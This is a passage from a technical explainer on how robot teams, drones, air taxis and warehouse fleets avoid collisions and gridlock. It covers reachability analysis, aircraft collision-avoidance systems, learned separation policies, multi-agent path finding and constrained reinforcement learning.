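| Drones with simple dynamics | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.8% | 93.7% |

Without the planner, nearly all the agents were safe, but many got stuck or took poor routes. The planner helped a great deal in two of these tasks but barely helped when each ground robot had its own goal. Where the robots divide the goals among themselves, some of the gain may come from better choices about which robot goes to which goal.

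Rewarding agents for arriving can also teach them to get out of deadlocks. In the GCBF+ experiments, agents trained by reinforcement learning with such a reward nearly always reached their goals, even in crowds where GCBF+ agents blocked one another, but they collided much more often because only a penalty discouraged collisions.

In the narrow corridor with a passing bay, steering to the right doesn't help. One robot has to drive away from its goal and wait in the bay, so the team needs to plan further ahead than the next command.

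## What happens when three or more vehicles meet at once?

A safety filter gives each pair of robots in a team its own constraint. This works for two robots that start far enough apart. With a third robot nearby, the manoeuvre that avoids one neighbour can cause a collision with the other. A crash can therefore be unavoidable for the group even though each pair would be safe on its own.

### States from which a crash is certain

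Reachability analysis calculates which states leave vehicles no way to avoid a collision. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, apply it to two aircraft as follows. For a given starting state, consider every combination of manoeuvres the two could fly, and note the smallest distance between them in each case. The value V of the state is the largest of these smallest distances:

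V(s) = max over both aircraft's manoeuvres of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of the distance at time t ].

If V is below the safety distance, the two aircraft cannot stay far enough apart, whatever they do. The states where this is true form the backward reachable tube, which a computer finds by working backwards from the collisions, much as it finds a shield's winning region. All other states belong to the pair's maximal safe set.

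The two robots in the narrow corridor had 0.8 metres of room left but needed 1 metre to stop, so they were inside this tube. On an open floor they could also have swerved, so the tube would have been smaller.

### Safe in pairs, doomed as a group

Suppose three robots are in the corridor. Each is 0.6 metres wide, and their centres must stay at least 0.7 metres apart. The blue robot stands still in the middle. The orange robot is 2.5 metres to its left and drives right at 2 m/s, while the green robot is 2.5 metres to its right and drives left at the same speed. Each robot can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s².

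| Pair | Distance between centres | Room beyond the minimum | Room needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange and blue | 2.5 m | 1.8 m | 1 m |
| Blue and green | 2.5 m | 1.8 m | 1 m |
| Orange and green | 5 m | 4.3 m | 4 m |

Every pair has enough room, but the first row is based on blue accelerating to the right, away from orange, and the second on blue accelerating to the left. Even if orange and green brake as hard as they can, each travels another 2 metres, so after two seconds their centres are at most 1 metre apart. Blue is between them and needs at least 1.2 metres to avoid touching either, so a crash was unavoidable from the start.

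If orange and green had each started 2.7 metres from blue, all three robots could have stayed safe. If they start between 2.35 and 2.7 metres away, every pairwise check passes, but the robots are certain to break the 0.7-metre minimum and, below 2.6 metres, to collide. Reachability researchers call such a state a "leaky corner".

Choi and colleagues give an example with air taxis. Taxi 1 flies east at 110 knots. Taxi 2 starts 1.3 km east and 300 metres north of taxi 1, and flies south-southwest at the same speed. Taxi 3 starts 1.3 km east and 600 metres south of taxi 1, and flies west at 60 knots. Safety filters prevent a conflict when only the first two taxis are present. When the third is added, each pair still starts in its maximal safe set, but the taxis come too close even though all three are trying to avoid it.

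RSS avoids this kind of contradiction for cars, because braking hard enough satisfies all of its limits at once. An air taxi that relies on its wings for lift doesn't have that option, because it can't stop in mid-air.

### Why nobody computes the group's safe set

In principle, the same calculation works for three aircraft. Choi and colleagues describe an air taxi with four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. A pair needs only five, because relative position and relative heading take three numbers and the two speeds take the others. They computed V for a pair in less than an hour, and the result applies to every pair.

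Describing the state of three taxis takes nine numbers, and describing four takes thirteen. On a grid with 50 values for each number, a pair has about 300 million states and a group of three has 6.25 million times as many. If the computation took an hour for a pair, it would take about 700 years for a group of three. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger groups, but Choi and colleagues point out that such a network can't be reused for different agents and that certifying its safe set remains an open problem.

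In one alternative, from *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020), a robot lists the safe controls for each neighbour that is dangerously close, then picks one that appears on all the lists. If no such control exists, the method no longer strictly guarantees safety. In the corridor, this would happen to Blue when avoiding one neighbour required it to accelerate left and avoiding the other required it to accelerate right.

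*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) takes a method that works for a few vehicles, such as three, and divides a larger group into teams that the method can handle. The vehicles have to cooperate, so the approach doesn't help with a vehicle that ignores it.

### How aircraft avoid one another

Aviation mostly prevents three aircraft from meeting in the first place. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe three layers of protection:

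- Strategic separation happens before take-off, through flight plans and the design of the airspace. Eastbound aircraft, for instance, fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones.
- Tactical separation happens in flight, through instructions from air traffic controllers. Where there are none, pilots look out for each other.
- Collision avoidance systems on board are the last resort, and are most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

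Together with better radar and training, these layers have made collisions between airliners extremely rare. Worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell nearly 100-fold, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Light aircraft in the United States, whose pilots often rely on eyesight, collide about 160 times as often.

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and predicts their paths by assuming they fly in straight lines. If the prediction shows another aircraft, the "intruder", soon passing too close, TCAS first warns the pilots and then instructs them to climb or descend. It chooses the direction that gives the larger vertical gap, and then the gentlest instruction that makes the gap large enough.

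Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and TCAS requires a vertical gap of 400 feet. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react. The instruction "Do not climb" would produce no gap. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute for the remaining 20 seconds would produce a gap of almost 500 feet, so TCAS does not need to order a steeper descent.

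Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey it. TCAS predicts each aircraft's path as a straight line, and these predictions can fail when people act unexpectedly. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another.

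The successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules with a table of expected penalties. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for every instruction in every state, allowing for random movements by the intruder and slow reactions by the pilot. In flight, ACAS X uses the table to choose the instruction with the lowest expected penalty, averaged over the states that fit its uncertain measurements.

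In one illustration by Katz and colleagues, the table contains no instruction for the moments just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would still help. These states form the pair's backward reachable tube, which appears as a notch in a chart of the best actions.

To keep the table small, the vertical version uses only five variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. These variables can describe only one intruder.

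### A second intruder

When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and tells the other what not to do. If it descends, for example, it sends "Do Not Descend". This works for two aircraft because one can go up and the other down. If three aircraft converge at the same altitude, at least two must move in the same direction or one must stay level.

TCAS and ACAS X both have rules for several intruders. TCAS works out an instruction for each intruder separately. If the instructions all point in the same direction, it gives the strongest. Otherwise, it applies a set of hand-written rules. ACAS X scores each instruction against each intruder and picks the one whose worst score is best. The following example uses invented scores, where 0 is ideal.

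| Instruction | Against intruder A, above | Against intruder B, below | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | −90 | −5 | −90 |
| Descend | −5 | −90 | −90 |
| None | −40 | −40 | −40 |

ACAS X would give no instruction. If B were further away and descending scored −20 against B, ACAS X would tell the pilot to descend.

This is a sensible compromise, but the scores can be too optimistic. The −40 against A includes the option to descend later if A keeps coming, and the −40 against B includes the option to climb later. The aircraft can't do both, so its true score may be worse than −40. The earlier weakness remains because each column accounts for only one intruder.

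TCAS and ACAS X handle conflicts among three or more vehicles by combining answers worked out for pairs, so Choi and colleagues slightly overstate the limitation when they write that these systems assume no more than two vehicles in any conflict. Designers test the systems largely on simulated encounters between two aircraft, so the results give less evidence about encounters among three.

### Drones and air taxis

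Most encounters today involve a single intruder because the first two layers keep traffic spread out. If aircraft flew at random, ten times as many in the same airspace would produce about 100 times as many encounters between two aircraft and 1,000 times as many among three. Real traffic is not random, but delivery drones and air taxis that share corridors and landing sites would tend to bunch together.

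ACAS X has versions for drones (Xu), small drones (sXu), and helicopters and other rotorcraft (Xr). Because some of these aircraft climb slowly, these versions can also issue instructions to turn. Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear, and ACAS Xu looks it up in a second table.

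The standards are still incomplete. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, invited comments on a draft for ACAS Xr until May 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). In June, it followed with a draft on tracking equipment for smaller drones and rotorcraft (*Open Consultation for ED-355*, 2026). In the United States, new equipment standards from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took effect on 26 February 2026 and include a class of radar meant to support ACAS Xu, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace.

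Drones also have trouble detecting one another. Most crewed aircraft in busy airspace broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and drones can receive these broadcasts. But federal rules generally stop drones from transmitting on ADS-B, partly because so many could saturate the frequencies, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The FAA wants a new two-way technology but had set no clear milestones for it. By December 2025, it had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, most of them relying on ADS-B reception.

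The detect-and-avoid standard from ASTM (2025), another standards body, sets safety thresholds for drones that meet crewed aircraft. It also defines a measure for collisions between two drones but leaves the thresholds to future work. A US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review four days before the deadline. The proposed rule would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones.

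### Learning to keep a distance

A learned policy can process all of an aircraft's neighbours at once instead of combining results for separate pairs. Brittain and Wei developed an influential series of such policies for the tactical layer. Early networks had a fixed number of inputs, so a network built for ten aircraft couldn't handle an eleventh. Later networks use attention, which gives each neighbour a learned weight and accepts any number of neighbours.

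In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained a policy of this kind on many randomly generated route layouts and traffic densities. At each step, an aircraft speeds up by 5 knots, slows down by 5 knots or holds its speed. The best network had a single layer. Its rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet, was close to zero, and its losses of separation were shorter than those of deeper networks. If speed changes fail, the design relies on TCAS or ACAS X as the last resort.

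In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two delivery companies shared simulated airspace over a suburb of Dallas. Each fleet trained its own policy and kept it private. The two learned policies settled into a stable pattern that kept the drones apart, and they resolved conflicts better than two rule-based methods. But the pattern favoured the fleet with better equipment, so a company with weaker drones might have to give way more often.

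These policies learn safety from a penalty. Sharifi and colleagues subtract 1 point when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, and much less at distances up to 500 metres (0.05 at 300 metres, for example). A drone also loses 1 point if it hasn't arrived after 18 minutes. No regulator would accept giving that delay the same weight as a near collision.

Near-collision rates are hard to compare across studies because they define a near-collision differently. For crewed aircraft, it usually means a gap of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Sharifi and colleagues use 100 metres (about 330 feet) horizontally and ignore vertical distance. The policies also depend on accurate position broadcasts. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) trains drones to cope with degraded or faked GPS signals, and *Runtime Safety Filtering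 for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) adds a safety filter to a learned policy to address the same problem.

### Layered Safe MARL

Layered Safe MARL, a method from Choi and colleagues, combines a learned policy with a filter. The policy is meant to keep an agent from meeting several others at once, and the filter handles the meetings that still occur.

The policy's task rests on a theorem about when pairwise safety is enough. Besides V, which assumes that both agents cooperate, the theorem uses a stricter value, V_worst, which assumes that the other agent tries to cause a collision. An agent can avoid all its neighbours if

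1. each pair it forms with a neighbour is in that pair's maximal safe set, and
2. at most one neighbour is close enough to be dangerous in the worst case.

The agent then coordinates with that one neighbour, and the others can stay clear whatever it does. In the three-robot corridor, the second condition fails because orange and green are both dangerous to blue.

Checking V_worst for every pair takes a lot of computation, so the method simplifies it to a "conflict range". Beyond this distance, a neighbour should be harmless whatever it does. During training, an agent loses reward when at least two neighbours are within the range and one of them is approaching. The penalty for each neighbour is

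max(0, r_conflict − D) × max(0, −p · v),

where r_conflict is the conflict range, D is the distance to the neighbour, and p and v are its relative position and velocity. Suppose the range is 1 metre, one neighbour is 0.8 metres away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, and another is 0.6 metres away and leaving. The first contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the second nothing. If the first were alone, there would be no penalty. The agent therefore learns to avoid crowds without learning to avoid every encounter.

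The ranges used in the experiments seem too short for the theorem. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, the range is 4,600 feet. Two taxis that meet head-on at 110 knots from that distance can only just stay 2,200 feet apart if both turn away as sharply as they can. If only one turns and both hold their speed, they come within about 1,350 feet of each other. This doesn't weaken the filter, because the range only affects the reward in training. But staying out of the range doesn't give the protection the theorem describes.

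In flight, each agent calculates V minus the safety distance for every neighbour it can see. This difference is the control barrier function, and the neighbour with the lowest value is the most urgent. The filter then makes the smallest change to the two agents' actions that keeps the pair safe. Both agents solve the same problem, so each can apply its own part of the solution without further communication.

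Two agents can share the work of avoiding each other if each is the other's most urgent neighbour. In the corridor, orange and green would both choose blue, but blue could choose only one of them. If it chose orange, green would still rely on blue to help keep the two of them apart.

The researchers introduce the filter gradually, because an agent that is always being corrected learns little about its task. The first half of training has no filter and no penalty. After that, the filter is active, the safety distance grows from zero to its full value, and the conflict range grows in proportion.

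### Results with drones and air taxis

In simulation, Choi and colleagues compared their method with DG-PPO, which learns a barrier function without a model of the drones, and with a hand-designed "exponential" barrier function that does not account for the motors' limits. They trained with four drones and tested each method in 25 runs per setting. They measured near collisions as the share of recorded moments when drones were less than 0.5 metres apart.

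| Drones in test | Method | Reached the goal | Near collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | DG-PPO | 96% | 0.04% |
| 4 | Exponential barrier function | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | Layered Safe MARL | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | DG-PPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| 8 | Exponential barrier function | 93% | 8.8% |
| 8 | Layered Safe MARL | 100% | 0% |

The difference with eight drones is large, although DG-PPO had the harder task of learning without a model. The paper's claim that its method "guarantees 100% safety" here is too strong, because a method that failed in one run in ten would still have a 7% chance of completing 25 runs without a failure.

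Another experiment tested which parts of the training mattered. All the drones flew with the filter, so they differed only in how they had been trained. With six drones and three waypoints each, agents trained without the filter or any safety penalty reached 2.11 waypoints on average, while those trained with the full method reached 2.42. Agents trained with everything except the conflict penalty reached 2.33, so most of the improvement came from learning with the filter and introducing it gradually.

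The researchers also flew three small Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint, so that drone had to come round again.

Air taxis are a harder test because they turn slowly and can't hover in this simulation. In one scenario, eight taxis from around San Francisco Bay merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 taxis used two corridors that crossed. The taxis had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. "Crowding" in the table is the share of instances with several neighbours inside the conflict range.

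| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Near collisions | Crowding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Full method | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter, no penalty | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Full method | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

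The full method cut travel times by a third in both scenarios, but its effect on safety was less consistent. Near collisions fell by more than half in the merging scenario, but at the crossing they were almost as common as with training that ignored safety. The conflict penalty mattered much more for the air taxis than for the drones. Without it, training with the filter made the taxis faster but more than doubled their near collisions at the crossing. This fits the idea behind the method, since air taxis have to stay out of crowds, whereas a drone can usually stop after entering one.

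Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only pairs. The theorem is also framed from one agent's point of view, so two of its neighbours may still interfere with each other. The method works only in two dimensions, so it cannot use the climbs and descents that TCAS relies on. In the hardware test, cameras in the room supplied the drones' positions, and the researchers did not study the effect of limited communication range. They present the air-taxi simulations as a guide to emergencies in which central traffic control fails during heavy traffic, and they expect a working traffic system to be considerably safer.

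## How do warehouse fleets avoid collisions and gridlock?

Warehouse robots meet in groups far more often than aircraft do, but they can stop, and one operator plans all their routes. Keeping thousands of them moving is harder than preventing collisions.

The standard model of this problem is multi-agent path finding. As in the earlier corridor examples, robots move at most one cell per step and may not share or swap cells. Path-finding planners only have to get each robot to a goal, so they can handle much larger teams than planners for the more complex missions specified in temporal logic.

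Stern and colleagues list two common ways to score a plan: the number of steps until the last robot arrives, and the sum of all the robots' arrival times. In the "lifelong" version, which fits warehouses best, a robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches one. The usual score is then throughput, the average number of goals the fleet reaches per step.

### When the shortest paths collide

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a side cell B next to cell 2. The blue robot has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and the orange robot from cell 5 to cell 1. Each robot's shortest path takes four steps, but after two steps both robots would be in cell 3. As in the earlier corridor with a passing bay, one robot has to pull aside, and here it is blue:

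| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | B | B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Orange | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arrival times add up to 7 + 4 = 11, the lowest total of any safe plan. The total for the colliding paths is 8.

### Conflict-based search

Conflict-based search begins with every robot's shortest path and looks for the first conflict. At least one of the two robots has to change its path, so the search splits into two branches. *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) explains that each branch adds a constraint on one of the robots. In the corridor, one branch forbids blue from being in cell 3 at step 2, and the other forbids orange from being there. The planner finds a new shortest path for the constrained robot and continues with whichever branch has the lowest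 total.

In the first branch, blue waits for one step, which raises the total to 9. But blue is then in cell 2 when orange is in cell 3, and they would swap cells at the next step. The search splits again, forbidding blue's move in one branch and orange's in the other. Every branch with a total of 8, 9 or 10 contains another conflict, and the planner has to work through all these branches before it accepts a plan with a total of 11.

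Because the search always continues with the branch that has the lowest total, the first conflict-free plan it finds has the lowest possible total. If the robots follow that plan exactly, they all reach their goals without colliding. But finding the best plan is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Faster versions accept a plan whose total is, say, up to twice the minimum, and can handle hundreds of robots. If no plan exists, as in the corridor without its side cell, the basic search never ends, because a robot can always wait one more step.

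### Deciding one step at a time

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) plans only the next step. Each robot has a priority and ranks its possible moves by how close they bring it to its goal. Starting with the highest priority, each robot reserves its best available cell. If a robot with lower priority is standing there, that second robot inherits the higher priority and must find another cell, which may require a third robot to move. If the second robot has nowhere to go, the first robot tries its next choice.

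No two robots can reserve the same cell, and PIBT also rules out swaps, so every step is free of collisions. Reaching the goals is less certain. Suppose orange has the higher priority in the corridor. After two steps, orange is in cell 3 and blue is in cell 2. Orange requests cell 2, so blue has to leave. Cells 1 and B are equally far from blue's goal, and PIBT may pick either:

- If blue moves into B, orange drives past and both robots reach their goals.
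- If blue backs into cell 1, orange moves to cell 2 and requests cell 1. Blue has nowhere to go, and the two robots stay face to face forever.

*Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) gives a condition that prevents this. The robot with the highest priority can always take the next step towards its goal if, for example, the map is biconnected, meaning that blocking any single cell would leave the others connected. When that robot arrives, it drops to the lowest priority, so *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) concludes that every robot eventually reaches its goal. They may not all be at their goals at the same time, because a robot that has arrived may have to make way for others. This matters little in a warehouse where robots keep receiving new goals, since a robot that has arrived soon leaves.

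PIBT is fast enough to use inside stronger planners. LaCAM, for instance, runs it within a search over the whole team's positions, which lets LaCAM back out of dead ends. The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, tests such planners on lifelong problems. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024) describes WPPL, the 2023 winner. WPPL uses PIBT to draft a plan for several steps, then repeatedly replans small groups of robots to improve it. The winners' paper mentions problems with 10,000 robots, one second of planning time per step, or robots on 97.7% of the free cells. Gonzalez-Lorenzo and da Fonseca report in *Shadoks Approach for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* that another team, Shadoks, found the best solution to six of the ten problems.

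### Learned policies and the routines that repair them

A learned policy lets each robot choose its own moves from what it can see nearby. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained such a policy by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of an expert planner, and tested it with real and simulated robots in a mock factory. *PRIMAL2* (2020) extended the approach to lifelong path finding.

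The robots choose their moves separately, so two of them can pick the same cell. *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares how ten earlier policies deal with this. Nine, including PRIMAL and PRIMAL2, "freeze" the robots involved by using a separate rule that makes them stay where they are. Freezing prevents the collision but can cause a deadlock if the robots keep choosing the same clashing moves. The tenth, *SCRIMP* (2023), lets the robots choose again. Its training also includes a penalty of 2 points per collision, but the penalty alone doesn't prevent every clash.

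CS-PIBT, a more sophisticated repair routine, ranks each robot's possible moves by the network's probabilities instead of by distance, and PIBT then finds a combination without collisions. CS-PIBT works like a shield that checks only one step ahead. This is enough to prevent collisions on a grid because the robots can always stay where they are.

Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, tested the same networks with both repair routines in over 3,000 scenarios. With freezing, even a network trained on more than 700,000 examples did poorly on most maps. With CS-PIBT, a network trained for four minutes on about a hundredth of the data clearly beat EPH, a leading policy trained by reinforcement learning. But PIBT without any network did about as well, with more efficient routes, so much of the learned policy's apparent success came from its repair routine.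 CS-PIBT removed the collisions, but gridlock remained, mostly because robots parked on their goals and blocked others or because traffic jammed at bottlenecks.

Jiang and colleagues' system, SILLM, makes better use of learning. Its network imitates WPPL's central search method, and its robots share information with their neighbours. SILLM also uses CS-PIBT, so the network doesn't have to avoid every collision itself. The table shows throughput on a small and a large warehouse map. "Lanes" are preferred driving directions that alternate from one row or column to the next. Planning times are averages over six large maps.

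| Method | Goals per step, 600 robots | Goals per step, 10,000 robots | Planning time per step, 10,000 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIBT | 4.6 | 19.4 | 0.01 s |
| PIBT with lanes | 9.9 | 39.3 | 0.01 s |
| Follower (an earlier learned policy) | 6.7 | 16.3 | 4.1 s |
| SILLM's network without lanes | 8.7 | 27.3 | 0.02 s |
| SILLM's network with lanes | 14.3 | 42.2 | 0.02 s |
| WPPL | 13.9 | 42.8 | 4.1 s |

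On the large map, adding lanes doubled PIBT's throughput, and adding the network raised it by only another 7%. On the small map, where robots filled 47% of the free cells instead of 26%, the network added 44%. Learning seems to help most where robots are crowded. SILLM clearly beat WPPL on maps of Paris and Berlin, but in the large warehouse its main advantage was speed.

In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a billion examples of LaCAM's moves and added neither communication nor a central routine for resolving collisions. On tiny maps with narrow corridors and side cells, the largest version got all four robots to their goals in 99% of tests, compared with 76% for SCRIMP. Its robots took about twice as many steps in total as LaCAM's.

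The results for warehouses were more mixed. A mid-sized version of MAPF-GPT solved 94% of tests with 32 to 192 robots, but with more than 128 robots, SCRIMP succeeded more often than any version of MAPF-GPT, possibly because SCRIMP's robots can choose again after a clash. In lifelong tests on the same map, the mid-sized version reached 1.27 goals per step after extra training, while Follower reached 2.73.

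Each robot draws its move at random from the network's probabilities, without knowing what the others have drawn, so their moves can still clash. The MAPF-GPT paper does not explain how the simulator resolves these clashes. Its success rates, which measure how often robots arrive, therefore don't show how often their chosen moves would have collided.

A follow-up, *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025), trained the network on its own mistakes. While the robots move, a fast planner repeatedly estimates how many steps they still need. The estimate should fall as they approach their goals. If it rises, for example from 300 to 320, the robots have probably just made a bad move, so a more accurate planner works out a better continuation for the network to learn. With this training, a network with 2 million parameters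 matched the earlier one with 85 million. It can run with up to a million robots, though that number doesn't measure safety.

Other recent work builds learning into a planner. *GuardPIBT* (2026) trains a network to reorder the moves that PIBT considers for robots in three dimensions, but notes that the underlying planner still determines the final behaviour. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), an AI coding agent improves the planner's code. The agent started from PIBT and WPPL and worked on five problems from the 2024 League of Robot Runners, while a program checked the resulting routes.

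### From grid steps to real robots

Real robots don't move in equal steps. Suppose the cells are 1 metre long and a robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs ten seconds to cross five cells if it stops in each one, but only about 4.5 seconds if it drives straight through. A plan that counts both trips as five steps will soon be wrong about which robot reaches a junction first. At its top speed on the faster trip, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it has to reserve several cells ahead.

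Turning causes another problem because PIBT assumes that a robot assigned to leave its cell will be gone by the next step. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that the robot may have to rotate first, so its cell is still occupied when the next robot is due to enter. On a fine grid, a robot's body can also stick out into neighbouring cells, and *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) notes that robots in different cells can then collide.

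One way to handle delays is to use what Stern and colleagues describe as "k-robust" plans, which leave enough time between robots for any of them to run up to k steps late. Larger values of k make the robots wait more, and a longer delay can still cause a collision.

An execution layer can instead keep the plan's order and ignore its timetable. For each cell, it records the order in which the robots should pass through. A robot may enter only after the robot before it has left. In the corridor, the order for cell 2 is blue, orange, blue. If orange stalls in cell 3 for a minute, blue stays in the side cell a minute longer. If blue followed the timetable, it would drive back into the corridor and block orange.

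This rule prevents collisions no matter how late the robots are, as long as they obey it and report their positions correctly. It also prevents deadlock if every robot keeps moving when it can and no group of robots is waiting in a circle. Such a circle can arise when four robots on a two-by-two block are all planned to move clockwise at once. A planner that forbids only shared cells and swaps would allow this, but under the execution rule each robot would wait for the next one to leave, so the planner has to rule out these rotations too.

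Jiang and colleagues used an execution layer of this kind, called an action dependency graph, to run SILLM on ten real robots. The robots reached their goals without colliding, using an external motion-capture system to track their positions. The trial was too small to show much about how a fleet of thousands would cope with breakdowns.

If a robot breaks down or a dropped parcel blocks a cell, every robot due to pass through that cell has to wait, and so do the robots behind them. A fixed order can also waste time at a junction by making one robot wait for another that is still far away. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) cites methods that change the order while the robots are driving. Any new order must avoid circular waiting, and robots still need new routes around a blocked cell.

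### What Amazon says about its fleet

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), from its robotics division, introduces four neural networks that predict how such fleets will move. They were trained on millions of robot-hours of data from Amazon's warehouses. Amazon wants to use the networks to forecast congestion, choose better routes and reschedule work before jams form, but according to the paper, these applications are still in development.

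The researchers tested the networks on a week of data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. Each network predicted the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead. The most accurate one predicted each robot's next action from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its predicted paths were 8.7 metres off on average, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in timing. It did better at predicting congestion, measured as the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. Its relative error was 3.4%, so if robots lost 20% of their time, the prediction would be off by about 0.7 percentage points. A network that treated the floor as an image had a relative error of 187%, and its predicted robots sometimes jumped across the floor.

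Even in these forecasts, a separate routine prevents collisions. For the most accurate network, the simulator processes the robots one after another. Each robot reserves the cells it needs, or waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. Another network may send two robots to the same cell. The simulator then accepts the move with the higher confidence and puts the other robot back where it was.

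The paper gives very little detail about how the real robots avoid each other. It mentions that one tie-breaking rule mirrors "live controller arbitration", but doesn't describe that controller or how it handles a robot that fails to stop. The results are evidence that Amazon can predict congestion, but the paper doesn't report whether there were any collisions or near misses, either in the forecasts or on the warehouse floors.

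## Can a learned policy avoid collisions without a permanent safety check?

Shields, safety filters and the repair routines of warehouse fleets stay on the whole time the robots run. They take computing time, depend on a model of how the robots move, and often require the robots to communicate. A policy that had learned not to collide would need none of this after training. Researchers have tried to train such policies by setting a limit on collisions, by training behind a safety filter and then removing it, and by giving simulated agents a very large amount of experience with one another.

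### A budget for collisions

Constrained training solves the problem

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J_R is the expected reward per run, J_C is the expected cost per run (such as the number of collisions) and d is the budget. The usual method puts a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

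λ_new = [λ + η(J_C − d)]₊,

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when the policy is under budget. In effect, λ is a penalty for crashing whose size the algorithm sets.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 but has a 5% chance of a collision, or a slow route, which earns 8 and is always safe. The budget is one collision per 100 trips. When λ is below 40, the fast route scores higher, because 10 − 0.05λ is more than 8. The robot then exceeds its budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 40, the slow route scores higher and λ falls. With η = 100, λ rises by 4 after each round on the fast route and falls by 1 after each round on the slow one, so the robot takes the fast route in about one round out of five. It meets the budget on average over training, but if training stops just after a round on the fast route, the finished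 policy crashes on 5% of its trips.

The best solution to this problem is a policy that picks the fast route at random on a fifth of its trips. It earns 8.4 on average, compared with 8 for a policy that never crashes, and its collision rate is exactly one per 100 trips. Whenever risk brings extra reward, the optimal policy takes as much risk as its budget allows. A limit on the average also permits severe violations. If two robots may overlap by 1 cm on average, they can overlap by 10 cm in one run out of ten if they don't overlap in the other nine.

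Setting the budget to zero causes a different problem. Costs can't be negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and a very large λ makes learning as noisy as a very large crash penalty does. The epigraph form, which researchers adapted to distributed robot teams in 2025, avoids the multiplier. Let L be the time a policy needs for its task and H its worst violation, which is negative if the robots keep some room to spare. The method looks for the smallest number z for which some policy satisfies

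max(L − z, H) ≤ 0.

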